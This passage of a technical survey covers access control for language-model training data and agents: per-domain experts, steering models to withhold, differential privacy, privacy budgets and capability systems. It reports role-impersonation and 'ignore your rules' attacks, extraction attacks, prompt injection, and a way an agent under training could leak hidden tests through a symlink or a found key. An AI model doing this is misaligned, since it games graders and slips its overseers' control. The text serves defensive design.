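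Tiwari and colleagues train on restricted data but confine each security domain, a body of data with a single set of permissions, to its own module. They start with a language model trained on public text. For each domain they add an expert, which in their main design is a few small extra layers, and train only those layers on the domain's data. The system can combine any permitted experts when a query arrives, so m domains require m experts instead of a separate model for each of the 2ᵐ combinations of domains.

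Training experts separately is not enough for noninterference if the component that chooses between them has learned from restricted data. In a mixture-of-experts model, a common kind of language model that uses only some of its modules for each input, this component is called a router, and developers normally train it on all the data. Its choices could then reveal something about a restricted domain, even if it activated only permitted experts.

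Tiwari and colleagues instead choose experts by rules that are meant to use only permitted domains. One rule represents each domain's text by an average vector, computed in advance. It compares a vector for the user's text with those of the permitted domains and selects the closest experts, three by default, with some preference for domains that have more data. Each selected expert predicts the next token, and the system averages the predictions. The weight of expert j is

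P(text so far | expert j) / Σᵢ P(text so far | expert i),

where the sum covers the selected experts. An expert that predicted the earlier text well therefore counts for more.

Another rule, meant for very large numbers of domains, sorts similar domains into clusters and searches only the nearest cluster. For each query, it recomputes the clusters' centres from the permitted domains alone. But the sorting uses the vectors of all domains, so a change in a restricted domain could move a permitted domain to another cluster and change which experts the search considers. Tiwari and colleagues present this rule as noninterfering, but by their own definition it seems to be so only if the sorting ignores restricted data.

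In the Reddit experiment, each forum was a domain, and the researchers tested 500 randomly chosen sets of permissions. With one permitted forum, perplexity was on average 11.5 percent lower than for the public model. With all 50, it was 38 percent lower, compared with 48 percent for a model fine-tuned on all the data regardless of permissions. Users without access to the forum a text came from still got most of the benefit if they could use enough of the other experts. A second experiment, with 79 code repositories and a different base model, OPT, reduced perplexity by 44 to 62 percent, depending on the programming language, compared with roughly 75 percent for unrestricted fine-tuning.

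The reported overhead was small, at most 1.9 percent more time per answer and 13 percent more memory per GPU. But these figures apply when three experts run at once on three GPUs, which takes about three times the hardware of an ordinary model. Merging the chosen experts' weights into a single expert removes most of the need for extra hardware, but it reduced the best improvement from 38 to 29 percent.

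*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar design to larger models and to data owners who will not share their data with anyone. Each owner receives a public model with seven billion parameters and trains a new expert alongside the frozen public one, so that the two work together. The owner then hands over the new expert's weights and a vector that describes the kind of text the expert suits. The combined model's router is a stack of these vectors. Anyone running the model can drop an owner's data without retraining by removing that owner's expert and vector.

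This holds for the basic version. Shi and colleagues also offer an optional step that tunes the router after the experts are combined. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble their private ones, and the developers adjust all the router's vectors together on those documents. One owner's private data can then affect the other owners' vectors through the choice of public documents, and removing that owner's expert does not undo this. The effect is probably tiny, but the tuned model does not strictly satisfy noninterference with respect to removed data. Skipping the tuning preserves the strict guarantee but lowers the average score on 31 tasks from 52.4 to 51.3.

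Noninterference also doesn't protect data from people who are allowed to use the expert trained on it. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from its mathematics data and counted how many it could complete almost word for word within ten attempts. The rate was 0.7 percent with the mathematics expert included and 0.1 percent for a public model that had never trained on the documents. An owner who shares an expert therefore releases something derived from the data, even without sharing the documents themselves.

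The designs differ most in what happens when permissions change.

| Change | One model per group | Retrieval | One expert per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gains or loses access to a domain | Switch the user to another model, or train one if none fits | Update the permission | Update the permission |
| One document becomes more restricted | Retrain every model that used it and still serves people who may no longer read it | Change its label | Retrain the expert that learned from it |
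| A new domain appears | Train a model for each new combination in use | Index the documents | Train one expert |

### Training or steering a model to withhold

Another approach lets restricted data into the model and tries to control its output. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues attached a role such as "CEO" or "IT Department Manager" to each request and fine-tuned models to grant or refuse it. They used invented organisations with 20 roles, in which managers inherit the permissions of the people below them. Some models only decided whether to grant access, while others wrote the answer or a refusal.

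The best model on each of Almheiri and colleagues' two datasets made the right decision about 90 percent of the time. These models wrongly granted 19 percent of unauthorised requests on one dataset and 25 percent on the other, mostly when the role was real but lacked the necessary permission or when its name was garbled. They almost never accepted a role from outside the organisation. In a separate test with false claims of authority, such as a user posing as the CEO, one model resisted 70 percent of the attempts, and 87 percent after training on similar examples. The researchers did not study how to change roles after fine-tuning, which would probably require more training.

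PermissionedLLMs and AdapterSwap tie separate adapters (small sets of added weights) to domains or access levels, so they are closer to the expert designs. A third system, sudoLLM, inserts secret signals into each query according to who is asking.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, control access with a secret key instead of a role. Their system, LOCKET, has one adapter trained on an organisation's original documents and another trained on a protected version, for example one with personal details masked. A user with access puts the key at the start of the prompt, and a small network selects the adapter from the model's internal state at that position. Later text cannot affect the choice, because the state at each position in this kind of model depends only on that position and earlier ones. When the researchers tried each of the 128,259 tokens in the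 model's vocabulary in the key's place, only the key unlocked the adapter trained on the original documents. To replace a stolen key, the organisation retrains only the small network.

Even with perfect routing, LOCKET leaked information about the restricted documents. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested whether an attacker could tell which legal documents the model had been trained on. They measured the attack by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect attack. The attack scored 0.689 with the correct key. With a wrong key, it still scored 0.628 when the second adapter was trained on masked documents, because masking a name leaves the rest of the document in the training data. The score fell to 0.503 when they trained the second adapter with differential privacy instead. As they acknowledge, LOCKET controls which adapter answers but not what the adapter has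 learned. If the second adapter had been trained only on public data, noninterference would have held for anyone without the key.

Two further methods adjust a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, consider a model that has a medical record in its prompt and a user who may see only some of its fields. They found that different permission instructions shift the activations in a small number of directions. PERMIT takes the activation vector h at a chosen layer, extracts its components z = Rh in those directions, transforms them with parameters W and b trained for the user's permission level, and adds the difference back:

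h′ = h + α Rᵀ(Wz + b − z).

The number α sets the strength of the change. In tests with Meta's Llama 3.1, 97 percent of answers disclosed restricted information when the model was given no information about permissions. A written instruction reduced this to 9 percent and PERMIT to zero. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the figures were 97, 42 and 2.5 percent. When prompts instructed Llama to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator, PERMIT's rate rose to 1 percent. Sun and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee and recommend PERMIT as an addition to ordinary access control. For records with separate fields, removing the forbidden fields before the record is given to the model is simpler. PERMIT would be more useful for free text, where nobody has marked which sentences are restricted.

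*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires no training. It averages the activations from sample queries for each department and uses the averages as reference points. If a new query's activations are close to the reference point for the user's department, the model answers normally. If they are far away, it refuses. In between, the method moves the activations towards that reference point and away from those of other departments. This added 10 to 25 percent to the response time. The violation rate, which counts restricted terms in the answers, was between 0.5 and 0.9 percent on three models, compared with 2.5 to 4.7 percent without any access rules. Because the rate was already low without rules, the ordinary questions were not a hard test. Attackers who pretended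 to have another role still succeeded in 8 to 10 percent of attempts, down from about 90 percent.

### Why a low leakage rate is not noninterference

A leakage rate is an average over the prompts that the researchers chose, and the results of Zhang and colleagues show how much it can depend on that choice. Noninterference has to hold for every query, including one that an attacker finds after many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking something, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A measured rate of zero is better evidence, but only about the kinds of attack tested.

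The two also differ in what they count as a leak. A leakage rate usually counts answers that contain recognisable restricted content. Noninterference forbids restricted data from having any effect on the probability of any answer, which rules out even the faint traces that revealed LOCKET's training documents. It also rules out refusals that depend on restricted data, because if a model refuses to discuss a merger only when it was trained on documents about one, the refusal confirms the merger.

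Noninterference is so strict that it forbids many effects that would harm nobody. Tiwari and colleagues propose a weaker condition as future work, in which restricted data may change the probability of an answer by at most a fixed factor. Noninterference also relies on correct labels. If someone has pasted a confidential paragraph into a document that everyone may read, a noninterfering system can repeat it to everyone. For a company that has to keep departments apart, the withholding methods are still weak as the only barrier. They are more useful behind one of the separated designs, where a failure exposes only data that the user was already allowed to read.

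### What separation costs

Critics of separate modules argue that a model learns more from combined data than its parts can learn alone. The Reddit and code experiments support this, since unrestricted fine-tuning beat the experts in both. On 24 tasks, FlexOlmo, with experts in mathematics, code and educational text, averaged 47.8, compared with 36.9 for the public model. A mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on the same data averaged 51.5 but needed about twice the computation. When limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo, and therefore to half the data, the joint model averaged 46.3.

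FlexOlmo scored slightly below the larger joint model in mathematics (50.7 against 53.4) and further below it in coding (17.3 against 27.0), where it also did worse than its own code expert alone. Separation therefore seems to reduce performance, but the amount depends on the task, and with a fixed budget other factors may outweigh the loss. Shi and colleagues also found that combining experts sometimes improved results on tasks where no single expert had beaten the public model.

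The other objection, from Sun and colleagues, is that designs with separate adapters scale poorly as roles and permission levels multiply. This is less of a problem when each expert corresponds to a body of data, because many roles can share the experts in different combinations. It becomes serious when almost every document has its own list of readers, as with email or shared files, because each domain then contains too little text to train a useful expert. Tiwari and colleagues accept that one adapter per user would be too expensive for a service with millions of users. Retrieval works better in such cases if the task needs only a few passages.

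In Job A, separating the licensed news from the customers' messages is easier than separating the customers' messages from each other. The email provider could train one expert on the news and another on the messages. The news-search team, which could not have the mixed model, could then use the public model with the news expert. But an expert trained on all the messages has every customer's restrictions, and splitting it by customer would defeat the purpose of the spam filter. The provider recognises a spam campaign partly because the same email has reached thousands of other people, while noninterference between customers means that one customer's mail may never affect the verdict on another's. To learn from all the mailboxes, the provider must justify removing the customers' labels from the finished model.

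## Releasing a model trained on restricted data

Declassification is the deliberate, authorised loosening of a label. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands survey attempts to define it precisely and point out that some programs would have no practical use without it. A program that computes an average from secret salaries has to reveal something about them. Even a rejected login leaks a little information, because the person learns that one string is not the password.

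Almost every useful model trained on restricted data is in the same position, because few if any of its intended users are allowed to read all of that data. Companies often open such models to more people without treating this as a decision about access. *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes a double standard in which a messaging app carefully controls who can read each message, while models trained on the same messages make predictions for everyone and often run on users' own devices.

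### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands classify declassification rules by what a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release happens and when. A rule that covers only one of these can fail. Suppose a rule lets a shop release at most four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase, for its records. The rule limits what is released but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker who can choose them can learn the whole number after a few purchases.

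| Question | What the rule limits | Possible rule for job A |
|---|---|---|
| What | The part or amount of the secret that may come out | Only the weights, and only if no customer's messages affected them by more than a set amount |
| Who | The people or programs that may order the release | The email provider acts for its customers, and the publisher decides about the news articles |
| Where | The point through which every release must pass | One release program may remove labels, and the trainer may not |
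| When | The time or event that must come first | Training has ended and a reviewer has checked the records of the run |

The question of who controls a release also covers outsiders who can influence it. Robust declassification requires that an attacker who interferes with the system learn no more than one who only watches it. This is hard to guarantee for job A, because anyone can add text to the training data by emailing a customer.

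Sabelfeld and Sands also propose that a permitted release must never hide a different leak. So for job A, approval to release the weights does not cover the training logs, which may contain parts of messages.

### Differential privacy as a measured release

Differential privacy answers the question of what with a number. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ only in one person's data. A training method f is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

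Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S could be the set of models that reveal Alice's account number when prompted for it. If training without Alice's data produces such a model with probability p, training with her data does so with probability at most e^ε · p + δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and 22,000 when ε is 10.

The δ is an extra allowance on top of that factor. It must be very small, because a program that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Wutschitz and colleagues give 1/(n log n) as the usual choice. They add that in theory only an ε of 1 or less offers meaningful protection, although values up to 10 have stopped known attacks in practice. An organisation therefore has to decide which values it accepts before it can treat differentially private training as a declassification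 step and give the weights a looser label than the data.

If ε and δ are both zero, the inequality becomes Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[f(D′) ∈ S]. It also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the two probabilities are equal. Changing one person's data at a time can turn any dataset into any other, and the probabilities stay equal at each step, so the private data has no effect on the model. This is noninterference. Wutschitz and colleagues consider this case equivalent to noninterference if all users have access to the data they contribute. For larger values, ε and δ measure how far training may depart from noninterference.

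The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes the ordinary training step in three ways. The trainer picks each example for a batch independently, with a small fixed probability. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, which is called clipping. Finally, it adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients:

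wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η / B) · (Σᵢ clip(gᵢ, C) + σC · z).

B is the expected batch size, z is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and σ sets the amount of noise. Clipping prevents any one example from moving the sum by more than C, and the noise is large enough to make a change of that size hard to detect. Random selection makes detection harder still, because an observer does not know which batches contained the example. An accounting program then calculates ε and δ for the whole run.

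The guarantee holds whatever the other records contain, so it still applies if outsiders have planted emails in the training data. It covers only results that depend on the data solely through the noisy sums. A log of the exact error on each batch is computed without the noise, so it keeps its label. A small ε is also not enough to lift the restrictions on job A's news articles, because the publisher's contract may forbid training on them for some purposes, however little they affect the weights.

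### When several records contain the same fact

The definition protects one unit of data at a time, but several units may contain the same fact. Take ε = 2 and δ = 0, known as pure differential privacy, and a fact that appears in five protected records. Replacing one of the records can change a probability by a factor of at most e². Replacing all five, one after another, gives

e² · e² · e² · e² · e² = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000.

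Suppose training without the fact would produce a model that reveals it once in 100,000 runs. If one record contains the fact, the probability can rise to at most 7.4 in 100,000. With five records the limit is 22 percent, and with six the formula gives more than 100 percent, so it no longer limits the probability. A nonzero δ also grows, by a factor of about 3,400 with five records. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that actual leakage is often lower than the provable bound.

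Brown and colleagues argue that messages routinely put one person's secrets in other people's records. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, Bob asks her about custody of the children, and Bob later mentions the divorce to Charlie. Removing everything Alice wrote leaves two messages that reveal the divorce, so a guarantee that covers all of one user's data doesn't fully protect her secret. Extending the guarantee to every conversation a user took part in would still leave out the one between Bob and Charlie. Some people have no records of their own in the dataset. In emails from the energy company Enron, Brown and colleagues found one in which an employee gave his wife's social security number to a colleague.

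A secret that many people know can still cause harm if a model reveals it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before they published anything. Removing duplicate texts from a model's training data would not have protected this secret, because the journalists' messages referred to it in different words.

In job A, differential privacy limits the influence of each mailbox on the filter, but not the influence of what many mailboxes have in common. The filter can therefore learn from a spam campaign that reaches a thousand mailboxes, as the provider needs. It can also learn from a company's confidential announcement to a thousand staff, so the announcement gets little protection.

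Another option is to make the secret itself the protected unit. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) requires a trained model to be nearly indistinguishable from one trained with the secret text masked. A group version masks a list of related passages, which may be spread over several records. This fits Alice's case better, but someone has to find every passage that reveals her secret.

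### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, was the largest openly available model trained from scratch with differential privacy when it appeared in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences, which is looser than the usual choice. The looser δ matters less than the worst case suggests, because the worst case is the publication of a whole record, and Gaussian noise does not fail that way.

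Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, averaging about 518,000 sequences per batch. Large batches help because the trainer adds noise once to the sum for the whole batch, so each example's share of the noise shrinks as the batch grows. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model's announcement, recommends a much smaller model and much larger batches than one would use without differential privacy.

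The guarantee protects each sequence, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one, so the protected unit doesn't consistently match a person or a document. The data pipeline could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. Ignoring δ, the bound for a text in seven sequences is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. They consider it better to protect each user when data clearly belongs to particular users, as the mailboxes in job A do.

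The loss of quality is large. The table compares VaultGemma's percentage scores with those of Gemma 3, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
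| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Google puts the gap at roughly five years of progress. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so the noise may not explain all of the difference. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which is larger but was trained on the same mixture of data. They asked the models to write encyclopaedia articles on scientific topics and checked the individual claims. On average, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3 percent for Gemma 2. GPT-2 reached 39.1 percent, although the Wikipedia articles used for checking were all written after its release.

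To test for memorisation, Google gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. Google found no exact or approximate matches. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test on 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7 percent for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 percent.

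This does not violate the guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. Since VaultGemma's training data is not public, Diwan and colleagues could not check how often it contained the passages. But their result shows that a test on randomly chosen samples can miss the text a model is most likely to reproduce.

Repetition does not always lead to memorisation. Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. VaultGemma was trained with a stricter ε and still reproduced some repeated text, probably because its batches were so large that the noise was small relative to what the examples had in common. ε limits what a model may reveal about one unit but does not predict what the model will learn.

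### Privacy budgets

A company rarely trains only one model on its data, and releases that are each harmless can together reveal a secret. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan et al., 2021) gives the example of publishing the average salary of all employees and the average without employee 1234. Neither average reveals anyone's salary, but anybody who has both and knows the number of employees can work out what employee 1234 earns. Differential privacy provides a way to add up the privacy losses from separate releases. In the simplest accounting, two computations on the same data with privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂, and their δ values also add up. More refined methods give lower totals.

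Lécuyer and colleagues used this to build Sage, an extra layer of access control for a machine-learning platform. Sage divides incoming data into blocks, for example one per day, and limits the total privacy loss of each block. Each job that trains on a block uses up part of its limit. Once the limit is reached, Sage retires the block and no later job may train on it. New blocks start with their whole limit unused, so training can go on indefinitely if data arrives fast enough.

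Suppose the email provider uses weekly blocks with a limit of ε = 10 and retrains its spam filter every week on the latest four blocks, with ε = 2. Each block is then part of four runs, which use 8 of its budget of 10. If another team wants to train an advertising model on an old block with ε = 3, Sage rejects the job, even if the team has permission to read the messages. Unlike an ordinary read permission, a privacy budget shrinks with each use. The provider can raise the limit, but doing so weakens its privacy guarantee to customers.

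Failed attempts also use up budget. Sage therefore starts training with a small ε or little data, and doubles one of them whenever the model misses its quality target. The failed attempts together use no more budget than the successful one, which uses at most twice the smallest sufficient amount. The whole search therefore uses at most four times that amount.

Time-based blocks protect single events, such as one message. A fact that appears in messages from five weeks is in five blocks, so its total privacy loss could reach 50 instead of 10. Protecting all of a user's data together avoids this for facts that only that user wrote about, but it is harder to sustain because the same people keep sending new messages. Luo and colleagues also support a compromise that protects all of a user's data from a given period, such as a day.

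PrivateKube adds privacy budgets to Kubernetes, widely used software that assigns programs to the machines in a cluster and allocates computing resources to them. A job submits a claim that lists the data blocks it will use and the privacy budget, ε, it needs from each. The scheduler must approve the claim before the job can download any data, and the job must record how much budget it used before it can upload the model. If the job stops early, the unused budget becomes available again. The scheduler grants a claim in full or not at all, because a job with too little budget might use it up producing a useless model.

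PrivateKube unlocks a block's privacy budget in steps to keep early jobs from using it all. If the block is meant to serve N jobs, each of the first N to request it unlocks 1/N of the budget. When several jobs are waiting, the scheduler ranks them by the most each requests from any one block and starts with the lowest. A job among the first N gets its request immediately if it asks for no more than 1/N of each block's budget.

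Both systems trust the training code. Luo and colleagues assume that programmers implement differential privacy correctly and that a job will not read the data if the scheduler refuses its claim. If a programmer forgot to clip the gradients, PrivateKube would still record the declared ε, though the real privacy loss could be far greater. Airavat, the MapReduce system, added the noise itself and confined the users' code, but this ruled out ordinary training scripts. A cluster could at least enforce the scheduler's refusals by withholding a block's credentials until the scheduler approves the claim.

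### Human review and filtering

An organisation can also have a person decide that a model is safe to release, as Meta does with some reclassifications. The reviewer must rely on tests to judge what the model might reveal, because reading the weights does not show this. Test results can depend on which passages are used, and VaultGemma's rose from zero to 7.6 percent when other researchers chose them. Brown and colleagues add that attacks improve over time, so a model that passes today's tests may leak later, when the organisation can no longer recall copies of the weights.

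Filtering declassifies data before training. A program removes the sensitive parts, and the organisation gives the rest a looser label. According to Brown and colleagues, this assumes that someone can specify what is private and that software can recognise and remove it. Filtering works best for information with a fixed format, such as card numbers. A filter may miss a number written out in words, and it has little chance of recognising that someone's question about custody reveals a divorce. A stricter filter may delete so much that the remaining text is useless. The trainer treats a missed secret like any other text, and nothing limits how well the model memorises it.

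Filtering and differential privacy don't settle whether the organisation should use the data at all, which depends on what people expected when they shared it. Brown and colleagues cite Crisis Text Line, a mental-health service that shared data from its conversations to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. They argue that sharing any of this data would violate the expectations of people who text a crisis counsellor, so better filtering would not have helped. A human reviewer can consider these expectations, although in this case the people in charge approved the sharing.

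The methods can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Google filtered certain personal information out of VaultGemma's data, then trained the model with differential privacy, which limits the effect of a secret the filter missed if that secret appears in only one sequence. In job A, a filter could remove account numbers, and differential privacy for each mailbox could limit what the model reveals about any one customer. Neither method would probably protect the confidential announcement in a thousand mailboxes. To protect it, someone at the provider would have to recognise that companies' internal mail needs separate treatment and exclude that mail before training.

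## Granting access through capabilities

Labels and release rules govern data that a job has already read. The job must first be given access to its files and services, and how that is done affects what else it can reach. Most operating systems attach permissions to an account, and every program that runs under the account gets all of them. The main alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants access to it.

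Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* traces the idea to a design that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn published in 1966. The system keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it. The program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it cannot even name an object that isn't on the list.

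*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that capabilities differ from access control lists in at least three practical ways that are missed when Lampson's matrix is used to present them as the same permissions stored by row instead of by column. First, an access control list belongs to the file, so a program needs a separate way to name the file, usually a path, and anyone can write down a path. Second, the list has to name its subjects, so administrators prefer a small, stable set, such as user accounts. Capability systems treat each running program as a separate subject, which suits job B because it opens a new sandbox for every rollout. Third, someone who may change one entry in an access control list can usually edit the whole list, while a program in a capability system manages only the capabilities it holds.

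### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ambient authority is access that a program uses without selecting it. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it supplies a path but no credential, and the system looks up what the program's account may do. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files first and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are references to open files. `cat` could do its work with access to nothing else.

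*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about what ambient authority can lead to. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare later made the compiler collect statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX, and gave it a licence to write files in that directory. SYSX also contained the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because of its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

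The compiler was a deputy with authority from both its user and its licence, and it had no way to indicate which one a request relied on. Hardy explains that it could not refuse all files in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to them. Refusing only BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, along with any added later. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The condition for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

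With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a reference to STAT alone, and the user would have passed a reference to the output file instead of its name. A user without write access to BILL could not have passed a reference that let the compiler write to it.

Job B's grader could make the same mistake as the compiler. It has permission to read the hidden tests, and it accepts a patch from the model. Suppose the patch adds a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path) that points to the tests. If the grader copies the patched files into an error report that the model later receives, it will use its own access to give the model the tests. The grader could not follow the link if it opened the patch's files through a reference that gave access only to the repository folder.

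Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that agents bring the problem back on a larger scale, because the person who sets the task, the model that picks the action and the software that holds the credentials are separate. They describe prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it reads, as a form of confused deputy, because the text's author can act with the user's authority. They recommend checking every tool call instead of relying on one broad credential issued at the start. Capabilities only partly solve this, because a model that properly holds two of them can still be prompted to use the wrong one.

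### How a program gets a capability

In what Miller and Shapiro call the object-capability model, a program can have a reference to an object only if it started with the reference, created the object, or received the reference from another program that already had it. The program passing on the reference must also hold a reference to the recipient. Miller and Shapiro summarise the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of programs have no reference between them, directly or through other programs, they can never gain one by their own actions.

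In the operating-system kernel seL4, the first program receives full rights to all the resources that remain once the kernel is running, according to seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That program then creates the other programs and passes rights to them. Whoever controls the first program therefore decides how rights are initially distributed.

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which includes what it can bring about through others. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it even though he has no permission to. They note that the principle of least privilege could refer to either, and that the difference is enormous. A list of job B's grants shows only permissions. To work out the sandbox's authority, we also need to know how the trainer and the grader behave.

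### Enforcement by the kernel

Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, and first appeared in version 9.0, according to the manual page that Debian publishes. *Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, describes how a program enters capability mode with one system call. Neither the program nor any process it starts can leave this mode. In this mode, the kernel refuses requests that rely on names shared by the whole system, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses. The program can use only the file descriptors it already holds or later receives.

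For example, if descriptor 4 is a capability for the folder `/lib`, the program may open `libc.so.7` relative to descriptor 4. The kernel refuses `../etc/passwd` and `/etc/passwd` because both lead outside the folder. Capsicum blocks every path that contains "..", even one that would stay inside the folder, because two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise escape by rearranging folders while the kernel checks a path.

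In ordinary Unix, a program with a read-only file descriptor can still change the file's permissions. Capsicum turns a descriptor into a capability by attaching a list of allowed operations, or rights, chosen from about 60. A program can make a new capability from an old one, but only with the same rights or fewer. The kernel checks those rights in the one function that converts descriptor numbers into references, so no system call can bypass the check.

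Sandboxing the network tool tcpdump took only about ten lines of code, and sandboxing the compression program gzip added only 2.4 milliseconds to its running time, whatever the size of the file. A data loader for job A could run in the same kind of sandbox, with a channel to the trainer and read-only capabilities for the folders of messages and articles. If someone used a malformed file to take control of the loader, the loader still could not open a network connection.

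Most training clusters run Linux, where the word "capability" means something else. Linux capabilities divide the administrator's powers into a fixed set of flags. One flag, CAP_CHOWN, lets a program change the owner of any file on the system. Miller and colleagues note that such flags cannot express access to one particular file.

### Strings that anyone can copy

A kernel protects references only on its own machine, and a large job runs on hundreds of machines. Clusters and cloud services therefore rely mostly on strings to grant access. A bearer token is a string that a service accepts from whoever presents it. A signed link is a web address that contains such a token. A cloud key is usually a longer-lived secret that a program uses to prove it may access an account.

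A signed link, like a capability, names a resource and grants access to it, but no kernel controls where the link goes. Miller and Shapiro observe that only knowledge limits access to data, so anyone who can work out a number has it, even if it is someone's private key. A string can leave a job through a log or a saved file, and a model that memorised a key during training can use it without being given it.

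This difference explains a long dispute about whether capabilities can enforce the Bell-LaPadula rules, under which secret information may not flow to public places. In 1984, Boebert described an attack that seemed to show they cannot. A program at the public level writes its own capability for a public file into that file. A program at the secret level may read the file, so it gets the capability and uses it to write secrets there. Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if a capability can travel wherever data can. The attack therefore succeeds with bearer tokens, but nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so the secret program would read the file's text and gain no new access.

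Microsoft's AI researchers put a signed link in a public code repository so that people could download open training data and image-recognition models. In September 2023, the security company Wiz disclosed that the link gave access to the whole storage account, which held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords and internal messages. The link, which was due to expire in 2051, also allowed writing and deleting, so an outsider could have replaced the models that other people downloaded.

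A read-only link to one folder that expired after a few weeks would have been enough. Bad links were also difficult to find and cancel. Anyone with the account's key could sign a link without contacting Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so Azure had no list of the links in use. Cancelling a link of this type meant replacing the key, which also cancelled every other link signed with it.

Capability systems can revoke access more selectively if someone prepares for it. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob her access to Carol. Using a method Redell published in 1974, she creates a forwarder, which passes Bob's messages to Carol, and she keeps a switch that turns it off. Bob receives only the forwarder. If he passes it to Ted, the switch cuts off both of them. However, a list of everyone with a direct reference to Carol does not include Bob, so an investigator who relies on the list will miss him.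 Revocation also cannot recall anything Bob has already copied.

### Two manifests for job B

The simplest way to run job B is with one service account, an account that belongs to a program and not to a person:

```
account agent-training (no expiry)
used by: trainer, model servers, grader, all sandboxes

  project storage      read, write, delete
  sandbox gateway      create, run commands, copy out, delete
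  secrets store        read
  package mirror       fetch
```

Project storage includes the hidden tests, the weights and the checkpoints. If a command in a sandbox finds the account's key, the model can use it to read the tests or overwrite a checkpoint. Separate grants would look like this:

```
trainer and model servers (until the run ends)
  starting weights, task descriptions   read
  this run's checkpoints and logs       read, add
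  sandbox gateway                       create, run commands,

copy out patch
  grader                                submit patch, receive reward

grader (one grant per patch, 20 minutes)
  patch                                 read
  fresh copy of the repository          read, write
  hidden tests for this task            read
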